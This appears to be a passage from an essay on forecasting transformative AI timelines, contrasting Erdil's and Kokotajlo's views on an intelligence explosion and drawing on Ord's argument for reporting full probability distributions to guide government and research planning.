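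They disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up its own development with a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. In an intelligence explosion, better AIs would use the same chips more efficiently to produce still better AIs, until years of progress took months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to make it likely. Kokotajlo thinks that AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

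Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation combines two quite different futures, one with an explosion before 2029 and one without. Suppose the explosion has a 20% chance and would lead to full automation by 2040. It then accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points he assigns to full automation by 2040, and the other 30 come from futures without an explosion before 2029. If 2029 arrives without one, the chance of full automation by 2040 falls to 30/80, or about 38%, and his median should move later. Someone who plans only for 2040 would be unprepared if the explosion happens and probably too early if it doesn't.

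### What to report and how to use it

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for reporting the whole probability distribution. Well-informed people still disagree widely, and he thinks it unreasonable for forecasters to believe it unlikely that some of the others see more clearly than they do. His median for AI that at least doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress is 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away. Even Kokotajlo's forecast is broad. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI as good as top experts at nearly everything, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, with a one-in-ten chance that it would take more than 25 years.

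A single number can't convey this uncertainty. In the log-normal example with a spread of 1.0, the most likely time is about 5.5 years away, the median is 15 years and the average is about 25. If the forecast were made at the end of 2026, three people could honestly summarize it as 2032, 2041 and 2051. Ord adds that listeners treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

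A useful forecast would state what is to arrive and the chance that it arrives within five, ten, 25 and 50 years, or never. It would also say how much weight the forecaster gives to current evidence and to a low prior, since that choice can move the median by decades. Like Yudkowsky's panel, the forecaster should name something that AI will probably not do in the next two years, so that others can check. Erdil has offered the opposite kind of test. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

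The logarithmic score also penalizes very wide forecasts. If AI arrives at the 15-year median, the forecast with a spread of 0.5 gave that date twice as much probability as the wider one. If AI arrives after three years, the wider forecast gave that date 24 times as much probability as the narrower one. The wider forecast therefore scores a little worse when the narrower one is right and much better when it is wrong, but a forecaster with good evidence should still narrow the range.

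For a government, the distribution matters more than the median. Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the credible range of dates to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Suppose a precaution would prevent $1 trillion of losses, but only if transformative AI arrives within five years. The precaution is worth up to $14 billion on the narrow forecast with a 15-year median, $136 billion on the wide one, and $75 billion if half the weight goes on the low prior.

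The chance that transformative AI arrives late also matters for planning. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have much effect and that transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. New research fields and organisations also take years to produce results. By 2035 different companies or countries may lead in AI, so a policy built closely around today's leaders could be useless.

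Uncertainty doesn't determine how much to slow AI development, if at all. Cowen is right that delay has drawbacks, and Erdil, despite his 20% estimate, thinks it is too early for a pause. But Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a workable plan whichever of them is right.

Waiting for a clear sign is a poor plan. Yudkowsky cites a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. He expects every sign of approaching AGI to be open to dispute in the same way, so nobody will feel safe being alarmed. A reader suggested asking researchers beforehand what their own alarm would be. That works only if people keep to the alarm they named, and some sceptics chose a new test after AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem.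 A government that wants to act on such a signal would have to write down the signal and its response in advance.
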